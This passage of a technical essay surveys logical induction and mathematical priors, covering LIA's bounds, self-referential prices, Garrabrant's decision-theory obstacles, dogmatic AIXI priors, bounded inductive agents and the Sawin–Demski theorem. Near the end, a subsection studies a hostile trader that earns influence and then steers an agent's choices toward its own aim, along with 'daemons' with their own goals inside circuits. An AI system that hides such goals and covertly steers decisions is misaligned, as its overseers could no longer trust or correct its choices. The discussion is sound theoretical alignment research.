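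These figures assume that each bet settles before the next one begins, that the informed trader is certain and reinvests all its money, and that no other trader exploits the pattern. In LIA, an open bet can tie up a trader's budget until a theorem settles it, although the trader may be able to sell earlier at a profit or spread its money over several bets. Another trader that exploits the same pattern may come much earlier in the list. A trader's weight in LIA never changes, but winning lets it afford larger orders, which make up for the low weight.

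Cautious traders prolong the influence of the starting weights. A trader that stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount multiplies its money by 1.2 with each win at 50 cents, so it needs about 228 wins to match 60 doublings. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders that all bet this cautiously. After 150 rounds, wealth was still spread much more evenly than it would have been under Bayes' rule.

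### A bound for LIA itself

For a single theorem φ that the deductive process has already released, the accounting behind LIA gives a bound. Suppose trader k starts with 1 dollar and, each day after φ's release, buys as many shares of φ as it has dollars.

1. Each share costs the price p and is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world. The day's order therefore multiplies the trader's money by 1 + (1 − p), and the trader never loses.
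2. On every day when the price is 90 cents or less, its money grows by at least 10%.
3. Its versions with different budgets have a combined weight of 2<sup>−k</sup>. By the same accounting as for the Occam bounds, trader k therefore gains less than 3 × 2<sup>k</sup> dollars.
4. If there are m such days after the trader has become active, (1.1)<sup>m</sup> is therefore less than 3 × 2<sup>k</sup> + 1.

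LIA can price φ at 90 cents or less on at most 20 days after the release if this trader is first on the list, and on at most 440 days if it is 59th. This limit grows only linearly with the trader's place on the list, even though the trader's weight shrinks exponentially.

Even with this bound, there is no computable deadline. The bound starts to apply only when the process releases φ, and nobody can calculate in general when that will be. It also limits the number of bad days without determining when the last one comes.

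### Disagreement from computing power

Two inductors can also differ because their designers protected them against different traders. The framework doesn't depend on polynomial time, so one can build an inductor that resists exponential-time traders by putting those traders on LIA's list instead. Every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader, so the new market still satisfies the original criterion.

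Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the claim that the 2<sup>n</sup>th digit of π is a 7. The claim is short, but the obvious way to check it is to calculate the digit, which takes a number of steps exponential in n. An exponential-time trader can do this on day n and bet on the answer, so an inductor that resists such traders learns to price φ<sub>n</sub> near 1 when it is true and near 0 when it is false. A polynomial-time trader needs a shortcut. If none exists, even using the market's prices, the digits look random to every such trader. Garrabrant and colleagues call sequences like this pseudorandom and prove that an ordinary inductor learns how often their sentences are true, so here it learns to give each φ<sub>n</sub> a probability of about 10% on day n.

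The two inductors would then differ by about 0.9 on one sentence in ten and by about 0.1 on the rest, for as long as they run. Each disagreement ends when the ordinary inductor learns the digit, but by then the two differ on newer sentences. This can happen even if neither inductor started with unusual probabilities for sentences about π. In the broad sense of "prior", however, the range of traders that an inductor has to resist is part of its prior, and in this case the prior's effect on the newest sentence does not fade.

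No computable inductor is the strongest. For any computable inductor, we can construct sentences about its own prices, like those in Section 4, and a slower inductor with enough time to calculate those prices will do better on them.

Some of the extra power is really extra thinking time. If one takes a polynomial-time inductor and keeps only its prices on days 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, the result is an exponential-time inductor, relative to a deductive process that one samples on the same days. The proof is short:

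1. Suppose an exponential-time trader exploits the thinned-out market. On its nth day it needs at most c × 2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> steps, for some constant c.
2. Let another trader place the same orders on the original market on days 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, and do nothing on other days.
3. On day 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>, a polynomial-time trader may take a number of steps polynomial in 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>. This is enough, because 2<sup>n</sup> eventually outgrows n<sup>c</sup>.
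4. The second trader therefore runs in polynomial time and exploits the original market, which is impossible.

The days are 4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296 and so on, so the ordinary inductor needs more than four billion days to reach the fifth day of the exponential-time one. The converse fails, because the prices on the days in between could be anything and might not even converge.

The amount of computation in a "day" can vary, so a designer can make an inductor converge in fewer days by making it do more work on each. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between the number of days and the work per day, but leave quantifying it to later work. They do not give a running time even for LIA, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. The choices that act as LIA's prior therefore also affect how long each day takes.

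### What this means in practice

LIA finds its prices by brute force. On day 10, with only ten sentences to price in steps of 2<sup>−10</sup>, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible price tables. For each table it tried, LIA would need to check up to 1,024 combinations of true and false.

*Logical induction in Python*, a published program, implements the algorithm and, according to its developer, puts simplicity before efficiency. After the first update in its example, "the sky is blue" has probability 1 and "the sky is blue or the sky is green" has probability 0. These prices are badly incoherent, but the criterion allows them on an early day. Listing all efficient traders would make even a small test impractical, so the user supplies them one at a time and chooses the order in which they enter.

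On one reading of these results, choosing a good prior is the whole practical problem. A reasoner that runs for a limited time benefits only from traders that get enough money and enough settled bets before it stops, and the limit theorems don't help to choose those traders. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies the missing piece as effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a related criterion for decision-making that agents with limited computing power can satisfy. They must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards, but the criterion sets no deadline for any test.

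Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that LIA has "abysmal runtime", but they hope the theory will serve as a guide. Their model is Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction, which consults many experts, rewards the accurate ones and penalizes complexity. Versions of this recipe are now common in statistics and machine learning. They suggest taking a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, and using standard methods such as gradient descent to find prices at which the traders' orders roughly balance. They wrote that it was still to be tested whether such a system would learn logical patterns well. They also expect logical inductors to replace logically omniscient reasoners in formal models, where running time matters less. *Math for AI safety* introduces logical inductors in a similar role, after discussing programs that give a statement no weight unless it has a proof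 within a fixed budget.

The comparison with Solomonoff supports the method more than the view that the prior doesn't matter. Someone would still have to choose the collection of fast traders, and the method wouldn't learn a pattern that none of them could exploit. The comparison is also weaker when answers come late. A weather forecaster can find out the next day how each expert did, whereas a proof may take centuries.

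Garrabrant and colleagues prove two results about the average difference between a logical inductor's probabilities and the truth, counting true sentences as 1 and false ones as 0. If a fast enough program can work out each answer before the inductor has to make its next prediction, this average tends to 0. Without such feedback, they prove only that the average keeps coming back close to 0, and it may drift far away in between.

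## Does the prior matter for beliefs about oneself and for choices?

PA can express statements about the output of any program, including the prices a logical inductor assigns to sentences. Some sentences are about their own price, which can help determine whether they are true. Similarly, when an agent uses a logical inductor to make decisions, its beliefs about an action help determine whether it ever learns what the action does.

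### A price that makes its sentence false

Every logical inductor learns its own prices. Let ψ<sub>n</sub> be the claim that the inductor's price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day n lies between a and b. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of ψ<sub>n</sub> on the same day tends to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false, except when the price of φ<sub>n</sub> is very close to a or b. They also prove that today's price for a sentence comes to match the price the inductor expects to give it on a chosen later day. For example, an inductor can't go on pricing new sentences at 30 cents while expecting to price them at 60 cents next week.

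The exception for close cases matters for sentences like the liar paradox. Fix a number p between 0 and 1, and let χ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below p". If p is 0.8, a price of 60 cents makes the sentence true and a price of 90 cents makes it false. Yet the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n tends to p in every logical inductor:

1. Suppose the price is below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some ε > 0. On each of these days the sentence is true, so a share costs less than p − ε and is worth 1 dollar.
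2. Let a trader buy shares below p − ε, and shrink its order smoothly to zero as the price rises from p − ε to p. It never buys at p or above, so every share it buys pays out.
3. The trader never holds more than one share in sentences that the deductive process has not yet settled. Its possible losses therefore stay below 1 dollar while its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market.
4. If the price is above p + ε on infinitely many days, the sentence is false on those days, and a trader that sells shares exploits the market in the same way.

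When the probability is closer to p, no efficient trader can profit, because it would have to buy just below p and sell just above, and traders cannot change their orders that abruptly. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow. If you grow confident that the claim is true, you should expect it to be false, and if you grow confident that it is false, you should expect it to be true. Your probability ends up so near 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

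The starting point has no effect on the limiting price here, but it can still affect whether the sentence is true. On a given day, one inductor might price its sentence just below 80 cents, which makes the sentence true, while another prices its own just above, which makes it false.

### Why averaging two inductors can fail

A Bayesian who can't decide between two coherent priors can average them and get another coherent prior. But the average of two logical inductors' prices may not be a logical inductor. In Section 4's example from *The set of logical inductors is not convex*, the first inductor prices liar-like sentences about itself near 50 cents, while the second has traders with enough time to work out which of those sentences are true. The average price is therefore above 50 cents for true sentences and below 50 cents for false ones, and a trader can exploit the difference.

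Unequal weights don't help. If the second inductor gets a weight of 1%, the prices tend to 50.5 cents for true sentences and 49.5 cents for false ones. A trader can still tell them apart and make about 49.5 cents on each share. To combine two inductors built like LIA, one can instead put the traders of both into a single market.

The same question arises for the limiting probabilities. In comments on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Sam Eisenstat points out that two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, but there are only countably many logical inductors, so most of these averages are not the limit of any inductor. He leaves open whether averages with computable weights are always the limit of some inductor. Another commenter asks whether averaging works if the traders in each market can see the other market's prices.

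### A price that makes itself right

A sentence can also depend on its own price in a way that confirms the price. Let d<sub>n</sub> be a number between 0 and 1 whose decimals are digits of π, so far out that no trader can predict them on day n. Let x be the price of ψ<sub>n</sub> on day n, and let ψ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "d<sub>n</sub> is less than 3x<sup>2</sup> − 2x<sup>3</sup>". If the price stayed at x, a share 3x<sup>2</sup> − 2x<sup>3</sup> of these sentences would be true:

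| Price | Proportion of sentences that are true | Average gain from buying a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | −0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Traders can make money at any price except the fixed points 0, 0.5 and 1, where the price equals the proportion of true sentences. Under the criterion, prices cannot stay away from all three, but they do not have to approach any particular one. Different logical inductors can give different prices, and LIA's prices depend on how it weights the programs that generate its traders.

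Two traders are enough to show how. Suppose an informed trader orders 3x<sup>2</sup> − 2x<sup>3</sup> − x shares, so that it buys when buying pays on average and sells when selling does. An optimist orders w(1 − x) shares, where w is its weight relative to the informed trader's. Their combined order is

(1 − x) × (x(2x − 1) + w).

The term x(2x − 1) is never below −1/8, so if w is more than 1/8, the order is zero only at a price of 1. At that price the sentence is true every day, so the optimist never loses money. If a pessimist instead orders −wx shares, with w still above 1/8, the only possible price is 0. At that price the sentence is always false, so the pessimist never loses money either. No proof will ever count against either trader.

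So the starting weights permanently affect the prices of decidable sentences. But the two inductors do not disagree about any fact, because each one's sentences are about its own prices, and each is right about them. If the sentence is "d<sub>n</sub> is less than x", every price is a fixed point, and the price can change from day to day without traders being able to exploit it.

### Actions an agent never tries

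*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that must take either 5 or 10 dollars each day. Its utility is 0.5 if it takes 5 and 1 if it takes 10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility given each action. It takes 5 if the expectation given 5 is higher, and 10 otherwise. With some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking 5 forever instead of learning to take 10.

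To build such an inductor, Garrabrant gives most of the starting money to one trader, which bets using conditional contracts. A contract on utility given an action, bought at price q, pays the utility minus q if the agent takes that action. If the agent does something else, the contract is void and nobody gains or loses. Traders can put such contracts together from ordinary shares. The rich trader uses them to hold the expected utility given 5 near 0.5 and the expected utility given 10 near 0. Each day then goes as follows:

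1. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
2. Its utility is 0.5, as the contracts on taking 5 predicted, so the rich trader loses nothing on them.
3. The contracts on taking 10 are void. The rich trader loses nothing on these either, although their price was wrong by almost a dollar.
4. Any trader that bought them as a bargain only gets its money back, so it has no more influence the next day than before.

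This does not contradict the theorems about logical inductors. The probability that the agent takes 10 tends to 0. Suppose it has fallen to 0.001. The probability that the agent takes 10 *and* gets a utility of 1 can then be anything from 0 to 0.001, and every value in this range is within 0.001 of the truth. But the probability of a utility of 1 given that the agent takes 10 is the second probability divided by the first, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. The theorem that conditional prices form a logical inductor doesn't apply here, because it covers only conditions that are consistent with the theory, and PA refutes the claim that this agent takes 10.

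The same agent takes 10 every day if it is given a different inductor. The prior can therefore have a lasting effect on an agent's choices, even when every relevant fact is decidable and easy to check.

In the comments on Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat notes that this particular problem can be solved, because it is easy to prove that taking 10 gives a utility of 1. If the inductor obeyed Boolean logic every day and gave probability 1 to whatever the process had already proved, the rich trader could not hold the price near 0. The example stands for harder decisions, where the agent can't prove an action's consequences in time and has to generalize from experience.

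### Trying everything occasionally

One remedy is to make the agent try each action now and then. Garrabrant adds two rules that override the comparison: take 5 if the price of "I take 5" is below ε, and take 10 if the price of "I take 10" is below ε. While the agent prefers 5, "I take 10" is in effect a liar-like sentence with p = ε, so its price tends to ε and the agent takes 10 on occasional days that traders cannot predict. Each time, the rich trader pays out nearly a dollar on contracts it sold for almost nothing, and eventually it runs out of money. The agent then takes 10 on all but a small fraction of days, about ε, whatever the starting weights.

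Removing the influence of the prior in this way is risky, because taking a bad action even once can be disastrous. An agent that makes a thousand decisions and tries a bad action with probability 1% each time will almost certainly take it at least once. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* led to several later posts about "density-zero" exploration, where the proportion of exploratory days tends to zero, and about a difficulty with it. For instance, an agent that explores with probability 1/n on day n never stops exploring, but explores only about 14 times in the first million days. This reduces the number of bad actions but does not eliminate the risk.

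Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An action the agent takes to explore can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, particularly if others are trying to predict the agent. Suppose the agent's score is the amount it takes plus 100 times the probability that its own inductor assigned that day to its taking 5. With ε at 1%, an agent that nearly always takes 5 scores about 5 + 99 = 104 on a typical day, while one that nearly always takes 10 scores about 10 + 1 = 11. But the inductor can't predict which days the agent will explore, so on any given day the second term is the same whichever action the agent takes, and taking 10 always looks 5 points better. The agent therefore learns to take 10 and scores about a tenth of what it could have. For the same reason, such an agent would learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar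 power that tries to imitate it.

### When an agent needs its prior

In Garrabrant's second obstacle, the agent would do better if it could return to an earlier state of belief. Each day the agent sees a random bit that a powerful predictor does not see. The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it also scores 100 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0.

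The best policy is to take 5 when the bit is 0 and 10 when it is 1, which scores 5 on half the days and 110 on the other half, an average of 57.5. But once the agent has seen the bit, taking 10 always looks better. If the bit is 0, the agent gains nothing from the prediction, and if the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had the bit been 0. So it always takes 10 and averages 10. Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping a secret, where people sometimes refuse to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that their refusals on other occasions reveal nothing.

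A Bayesian agent can solve this with updateless decision theory, which uses the prior to choose a whole policy in advance and never updates it on the observation. The prior therefore never washes out, because the agent keeps choosing by it however much it learns. Logical inductors have no such fixed prior. According to Garrabrant, universal inductors, which start with no axioms, were an attempt to supply one, but they do not work for this purpose.

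### A universal prior that keeps an agent in line

For Bayesian agents, one can calculate how small a change to the prior is enough to do lasting damage. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. AIXI starts from a universal prior, which gives positive weight to every computable environment, and chooses actions to maximize its expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so:

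1. Take an ordinary universal prior ξ, a computable policy π and a small number ε.
2. Imagine a "hell" environment. It behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure from π.
3. Make a new prior that mixes hell and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the new prior is universal too.
4. While the agent follows π, hell and ξ make the same predictions. Nothing the agent sees can change the ratio between them.
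5. If the agent departs from π, hell gives it 0 and ξ at most 1, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε). If it expects more than ε from following π, it will never depart.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI keeps predicting only a third of the bits correctly, although it would get half of them right by tossing a coin. In a choice between slot machines, it can get stuck on any machine with a positive average payout.

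The change to the prior is small by the usual measure. If ε is 0.01, the universal computer behind the dogmatic prior can run the original computer's programs after reading about seven extra bits. For a passive predictor, this would add at most about seven mistakes to the bound in Section 2. AIXI also learns to correctly predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but it never finds out that departing from that policy would not lead to hell.

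This does not happen in every setting. An agent that cares only about its next reward learns to predict sequences, because a threat about the future cannot deter it. The optimal Bayesian agent also succeeds in a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, provided it looks further and further ahead. Leike and Hutter still conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of universal computer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not include the mixture ξ itself, so the result does not depend on including ξ.

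Exploration helps here too. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores enough that, on average over time, its expected reward approaches the best available, whatever universal prior it uses. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard also compares the agent's expected reward only with the best it can still get, so an agent that falls into an inescapable trap, where every action gives a reward of 0, meets it perfectly.

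### Agents that test promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer build the testing of untried actions into the definition of a rational agent. Each day the agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one and gets a reward from 0 to 1. It also states an estimate of its reward in advance. The theory never refers to the rewards of options that the agent did not choose. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for it. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

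- It does not overestimate: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. On the days when the agent rejects the hypothesis, its record so far, meaning the rewards minus the promises on all its tests, must tend to minus infinity.

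The agent that always takes 5 and estimates 0.5 has to test the hypothesis "take 10 and expect 1", because the hypothesis predicts a higher reward every day. Each test gives exactly the predicted reward, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. A BRIA can therefore reject this hypothesis on only finitely many days. After that its estimate is 1, and to avoid overestimating, it must take 10 on all but a vanishing proportion of days. Rich traders and void contracts cannot prevent this, because only tests count as evidence.

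The general theorem is that if some option each day guarantees at least a certain reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, a BRIA's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those guaranteed amounts. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards are pseudorandom with a known average. For example, a BRIA learns to value a bet on a distant binary digit of π at 1/2.

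Oesterheld and colleagues show that BRIAs exist by running a daily auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. Unlike LIA's traders, the hypotheses also get an allowance. For instance, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i<sup>2</sup>) on day n. The total daily allowance shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so none stays too poor to be tested.

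The prior here is the order of the hypotheses, and it changes only how long this takes, though the difference can be enormous. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list is "take 5 and expect 0.5", which bids 0.5 every day, and only one other hypothesis matters, "take 10 and expect 1". If that one is third on the list, it has enough money to outbid the first after 51 days, and a single test then earns it enough to win every later auction. If it is tenth, it has to save for about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> days.

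Oesterheld and colleagues could have required agents to randomize, as other theories of learning do, but they object to making rationality depend on a source of randomness that the environment cannot predict. They also object to the usual aim of minimizing regret, the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best option. In one example, an agent chooses the first of two options with probability p. The first option gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses the first gets a reward of 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses the second has no regret but gets a reward of only 0.25.

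BRIAs also have limits. Testing a hypothesis means acting on it, so if a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a dangerous option, the agent must keep trying that option, though less and less often. The theory is also myopic, since it considers only the reward for the current decision. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* credits Oesterheld with solving the problem of untaken actions for single decisions, but treats planning over many steps as much harder. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that Oesterheld's examples involve only logical questions that can be settled by a fixed time, because the reward has to arrive. The theory therefore does not address bets on independent sentences, about which logical inductors can disagree forever.

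Even for repeated single decisions, the criterion does not always determine what an agent does. When two BRIAs play a game against each other, for any pattern of play that gives both more than they could guarantee themselves alone, some pair of BRIAs converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, one pair might nearly always cooperate, while another cooperates on a tenth of days and defects on the rest. As with self-fulfilling prices, each agent's expectations about the other can be correct in both cases, and which outcome they reach depends on how the agents are designed.

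### Traders that steer decisions

The rich trader in Garrabrant's example shows that a trader who gains influence early can control an agent's choices without losing money. Some researchers worry that a trader might do this to pursue its own aim, earning money through good predictions and then spending it on conditional contracts that favour certain actions. Such a trader would be hard to ignore if it calculated facts that no other trader had worked out. One commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested funding traders to bet on every action, so that the market never gives any action too low a probability. Eisenstat replied that the steering trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the actions that the trader steers it away from. Eisenstat described the hostile trader as something like a worst-case assumption, which probably points to real problems in very capable agents, though that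 is hard to establish. Another idea is to design the inductor to learn every fact that its traders calculate, which would leave them no private knowledge to trade on but might make the inductor much slower. *Open question* considers a related case, in which a circuit that solves some problem contains a "daemon", a part with its own goals. If the daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well, so perhaps the smallest circuit for a task contains no daemons. The post leaves this claim unproved. Even if true, the claim would not directly protect LIA, which gives money to every efficiently computable trader and not just to the smallest ones.

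## Can further conditions single out one right prior?

Coherence and the logical induction criterion leave a designer free to choose almost any probability for a single independent sentence. Researchers have tried to narrow the choice by constructing one natural prior or by listing properties a good prior should have. One such property, which Gaifman proposed in 1964, fixes the probability of every arithmetical sentence, but no program can approach the probabilities it requires.

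### Building a theory at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) introduced the random drawing of sentences that Eisenstat's prior in section 2 builds on. In both, a sentence's probability is the chance that it is ever drawn. Eisenstat's process discards only the sentences that Boolean logic rules out, while Demski's discards every sentence that first-order logic rules out. Demski's prior is therefore coherent before the reasoner has seen any proofs. For example, a theorem never contradicts the earlier sentences, so Demski's process is certain to draw it eventually.

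No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is contradictory, but a program can approximate this prior. To estimate the probability of A, it draws sentences, spends t steps looking for a contradiction after each draw, and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. When A or not-A comes up, it records which, increases t and starts again. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rare as t grows, and the fraction of runs that end in A converges to A's prior probability.

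Demski leaves open which process generates the sentences. The default is a simple grammar, which might write each symbol's number digit by digit, with probability 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. The number of predicate 1 then has probability 1/121, and that of predicate 1000 has probability 1/161,051. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the mathematics, but a sentence that mentions just one of these predicates, a single time, becomes 1,331 times more or less likely on each draw.

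Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, draw programs instead of sentences, using coin tosses as in Solomonoff's prior. Each program prints a list of sentences. If the list is consistent with the theory so far, they add the whole list to the theory, and otherwise they discard the program. If a program of k bits prints only the sentence φ, φ has a probability of at least 2<sup>−k</sup>, unless the axioms refute it.

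The choice of reference machine now replaces the choice of grammar, and it can matter just as much. For example, one machine prints "PA is consistent" unless its input begins with 000, in which case it runs an ordinary universal computer on the remaining bits. This machine is universal, and it makes ordinary programs only three bits longer. But the first program drawn prints "PA is consistent" with probability 7/8, so the prior gives that sentence a probability of at least 7/8. If the machine prints the negation instead, the sentence gets at most 1/8. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* sketches an argument, with an acknowledged gap, that this kind of prior also lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on empirical problems.

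### What the MIRI workshop asked for

Hahn lists four properties that the participants in the 2013 workshop wanted from a prior over a limited set S of sentences:

1. A program can calculate the prior from S and can quickly approximate the effect of adopting a new axiom.
2. As S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences joined S.
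3. A sentence of length ℓ has a probability of at least 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, unless coherence forces it to be 0.
4. If the reasoner learns that 90% of the sentences on some list are true, it gives each of them a probability of about 0.9, unless logic demands otherwise.

According to Hahn, Demski's prior has the second and third properties but would be hard to calculate quickly. Christiano pointed out that it also seems to lack the fourth. If we add the axiom that exactly 90 of 100 logically unrelated sentences are true, Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for each sentence it meets. After about 20 tosses it has made ten sentences false, and it must make all the rest true. It tends to meet short sentences first, so their probabilities are close to 0.5, whereas every sentence would have a probability of 0.9 if the order were random. The reasoner would expect short sentences to be exceptions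 to the trend just because they are short. This calculation leaves out random theories that explain the 90% by a general rule, which also carry some weight and could move the figure away from 0.5.

Christiano suggested choosing the coherent P that maximizes something like entropy. A simple version maximizes

−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where μ(φ) is 2<sup>−length(φ)</sup> and the sum covers all the sentences in S. This pushes every probability towards 1/2 as far as coherence allows, and short sentences count most. For a finite S there is exactly one maximum, because the function is strictly concave. The designer still chooses the language and the weights, and these affect the answer. Suppose exactly one of a, b and c is true, a has four times the weight of each of the others, and only these sentences and their negations count. The maximum then gives a about 0.44 and the others 0.28 each. With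 equal weights, all three would get 1/3.

*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes another rule for singling out one prior. The rule picks the probabilities with the highest accuracy score in the worst case, as if an adversary chose which sentences are true. The post nevertheless describes this prior as worse than Demski's.

Christiano's 2014 report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* focuses more on what a limited reasoner can calculate. It suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating them on observations. Christiano treats a mathematical theory as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that realistic observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. The algorithm specifies how to learn, but it requires relaxing logical consistency without losing useful inferences, which Christiano calls the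 core technical difficulty. Consistency can be relaxed in more than one way, so this is another choice that affects the early probabilities.

### Learning universal claims from their instances

Suppose a reasoner tests the claim "for every x, ψ(x)" on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it never fails. Gaifman's condition says that the probability of the universal claim should tend to 1 as the reasoner confirms all its instances. If P is coherent, the probability of the claim after the tests up to n is

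P(for every x, ψ(x)) / P(ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)),

because the claim implies each instance. Suppose the claim starts at 0.2. If the joint probability of the instances falls to 0.2, the ratio rises to 1. If it never falls below 0.25, the ratio stays at or below 0.8. The extra 0.05 belongs to completions in which every ordinary number passes the test but some non-standard number fails it.

Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther studied priors that satisfy this condition. They call an interpretation of the language "separating" if every universal claim that fails in it has a counterexample the language can name. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* proves that a prior can learn all the universal claims that hold in some separating interpretation if and only if it meets two requirements. The probability of a universal claim must equal the limit of the joint probabilities of its instances, and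 every sentence that holds in some separating interpretation must have positive probability.

A designer can build such a prior by listing all the sentences of this kind, choosing a separating interpretation for each, and choosing positive weights for these interpretations that add up to 1. The probability of φ is then the total weight of the interpretations in which φ is true. If the designer already has probabilities for some sentences, Hutter and his co-authors suggest extending them to the rest while staying as close as possible to a reference prior, as measured by relative entropy. This gives a unique answer for each reference prior, but the designer still has to choose the reference prior.

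For arithmetic, however, Gaifman's condition leaves nothing to choose. Let P be coherent over PA and satisfy the condition for every formula.

1. PA decides every sentence that a finite calculation can check, so P gives these sentences 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false.
2. Suppose P already does this for all the instances of a universal claim. If they are all true, any finite number of them have joint probability 1, so the claim has probability 1. If one is false, the claim has probability 0.
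3. "There is an x" means "not every x is not", so repeating step 2 covers every arithmetical sentence.

The only prior that qualifies gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No program's estimates can converge to it, because a formula of arithmetic can define the limit of any program's estimates, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can define arithmetical truth. Countable additivity doesn't require Gaifman's condition. Hutter and his co-authors prove that every coherent assignment corresponds to a countably additive probability over interpretations, including non-separating ones.

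Another approach, from *On Learning to Prove* (2019), assigns probabilities to the mutually exclusive possibilities in the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's classification of possible worlds. With one predicate, "red", the first level has three possibilities: everything is red, nothing is, or some things are and some are not. Giving each a positive weight ensures that "everything is red" starts with a probability above 0, but the classification does not determine how large the weight should be.

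### The Sawin–Demski theorem

A weaker requirement applies Gaifman's condition only to universal claims whose instances a program can check, which logicians call Π<sub>1</sub> sentences. Examples are "this program never halts" and "PA is consistent", which means that no proof in PA ends in a contradiction. PA proves each instance of a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so the condition requires the sentence to have probability 1. A reasoner that met this requirement would not make the permanent errors about halting described in section 4.

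Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that this comes at a high price. In their abstract, which MIRI published with the report in 2014, they state that any such reasoner with some plausible coherence properties gives "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities" to some short true Π<sub>2</sub> sentences. These have the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the rest. One version of the theorem is as follows. Suppose a program's estimates P<sub>n</sub>(φ) converge to P(φ) for every sentence φ. Then P cannot meet all of these conditions:

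- **Gaifman's condition for Π<sub>1</sub> sentences:** every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence has probability 1.
- **Non-dogmatism:** no true sentence has probability 0.
- **Weak coherence:** if χ has probability 1 and PA proves that χ and φ are not both true, φ has probability 0.

One can prove this with a program that refers to itself. Let φ be the sentence "this program halts on every input". On input k, the program searches for a day n ≥ k with P<sub>n</sub>(φ) < 1/k, and halts if it finds one.

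1. Suppose P(φ) is 0. Then the estimates eventually fall below 1/k for every k, so the program always halts. This makes φ a true sentence with probability 0, which violates non-dogmatism.
2. Suppose P(φ) is above 0. Then for some large k, the estimates stay at or above 1/k from day k onwards, and the program never halts on input k.
3. That the program never halts on input k is then a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so it has probability 1. It contradicts φ, so by weak coherence P(φ) is 0 after all.

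Without non-dogmatism, steps 2 and 3 still show that P(φ) is 0, and step 1 shows that φ is true. The reasoner is then certain of something false about a program that reads the reasoner's estimates.

The theorem uses a mild form of non-dogmatism. Logical inductors satisfy a stricter form, which gives positive probability to every sentence that the theory does not refute. Over PA, the stricter form conflicts with Gaifman's condition, because "PA is inconsistent" would need positive probability while Gaifman's condition would give "PA is consistent" probability 1. The theorem shows that the milder form also conflicts with Gaifman's condition.

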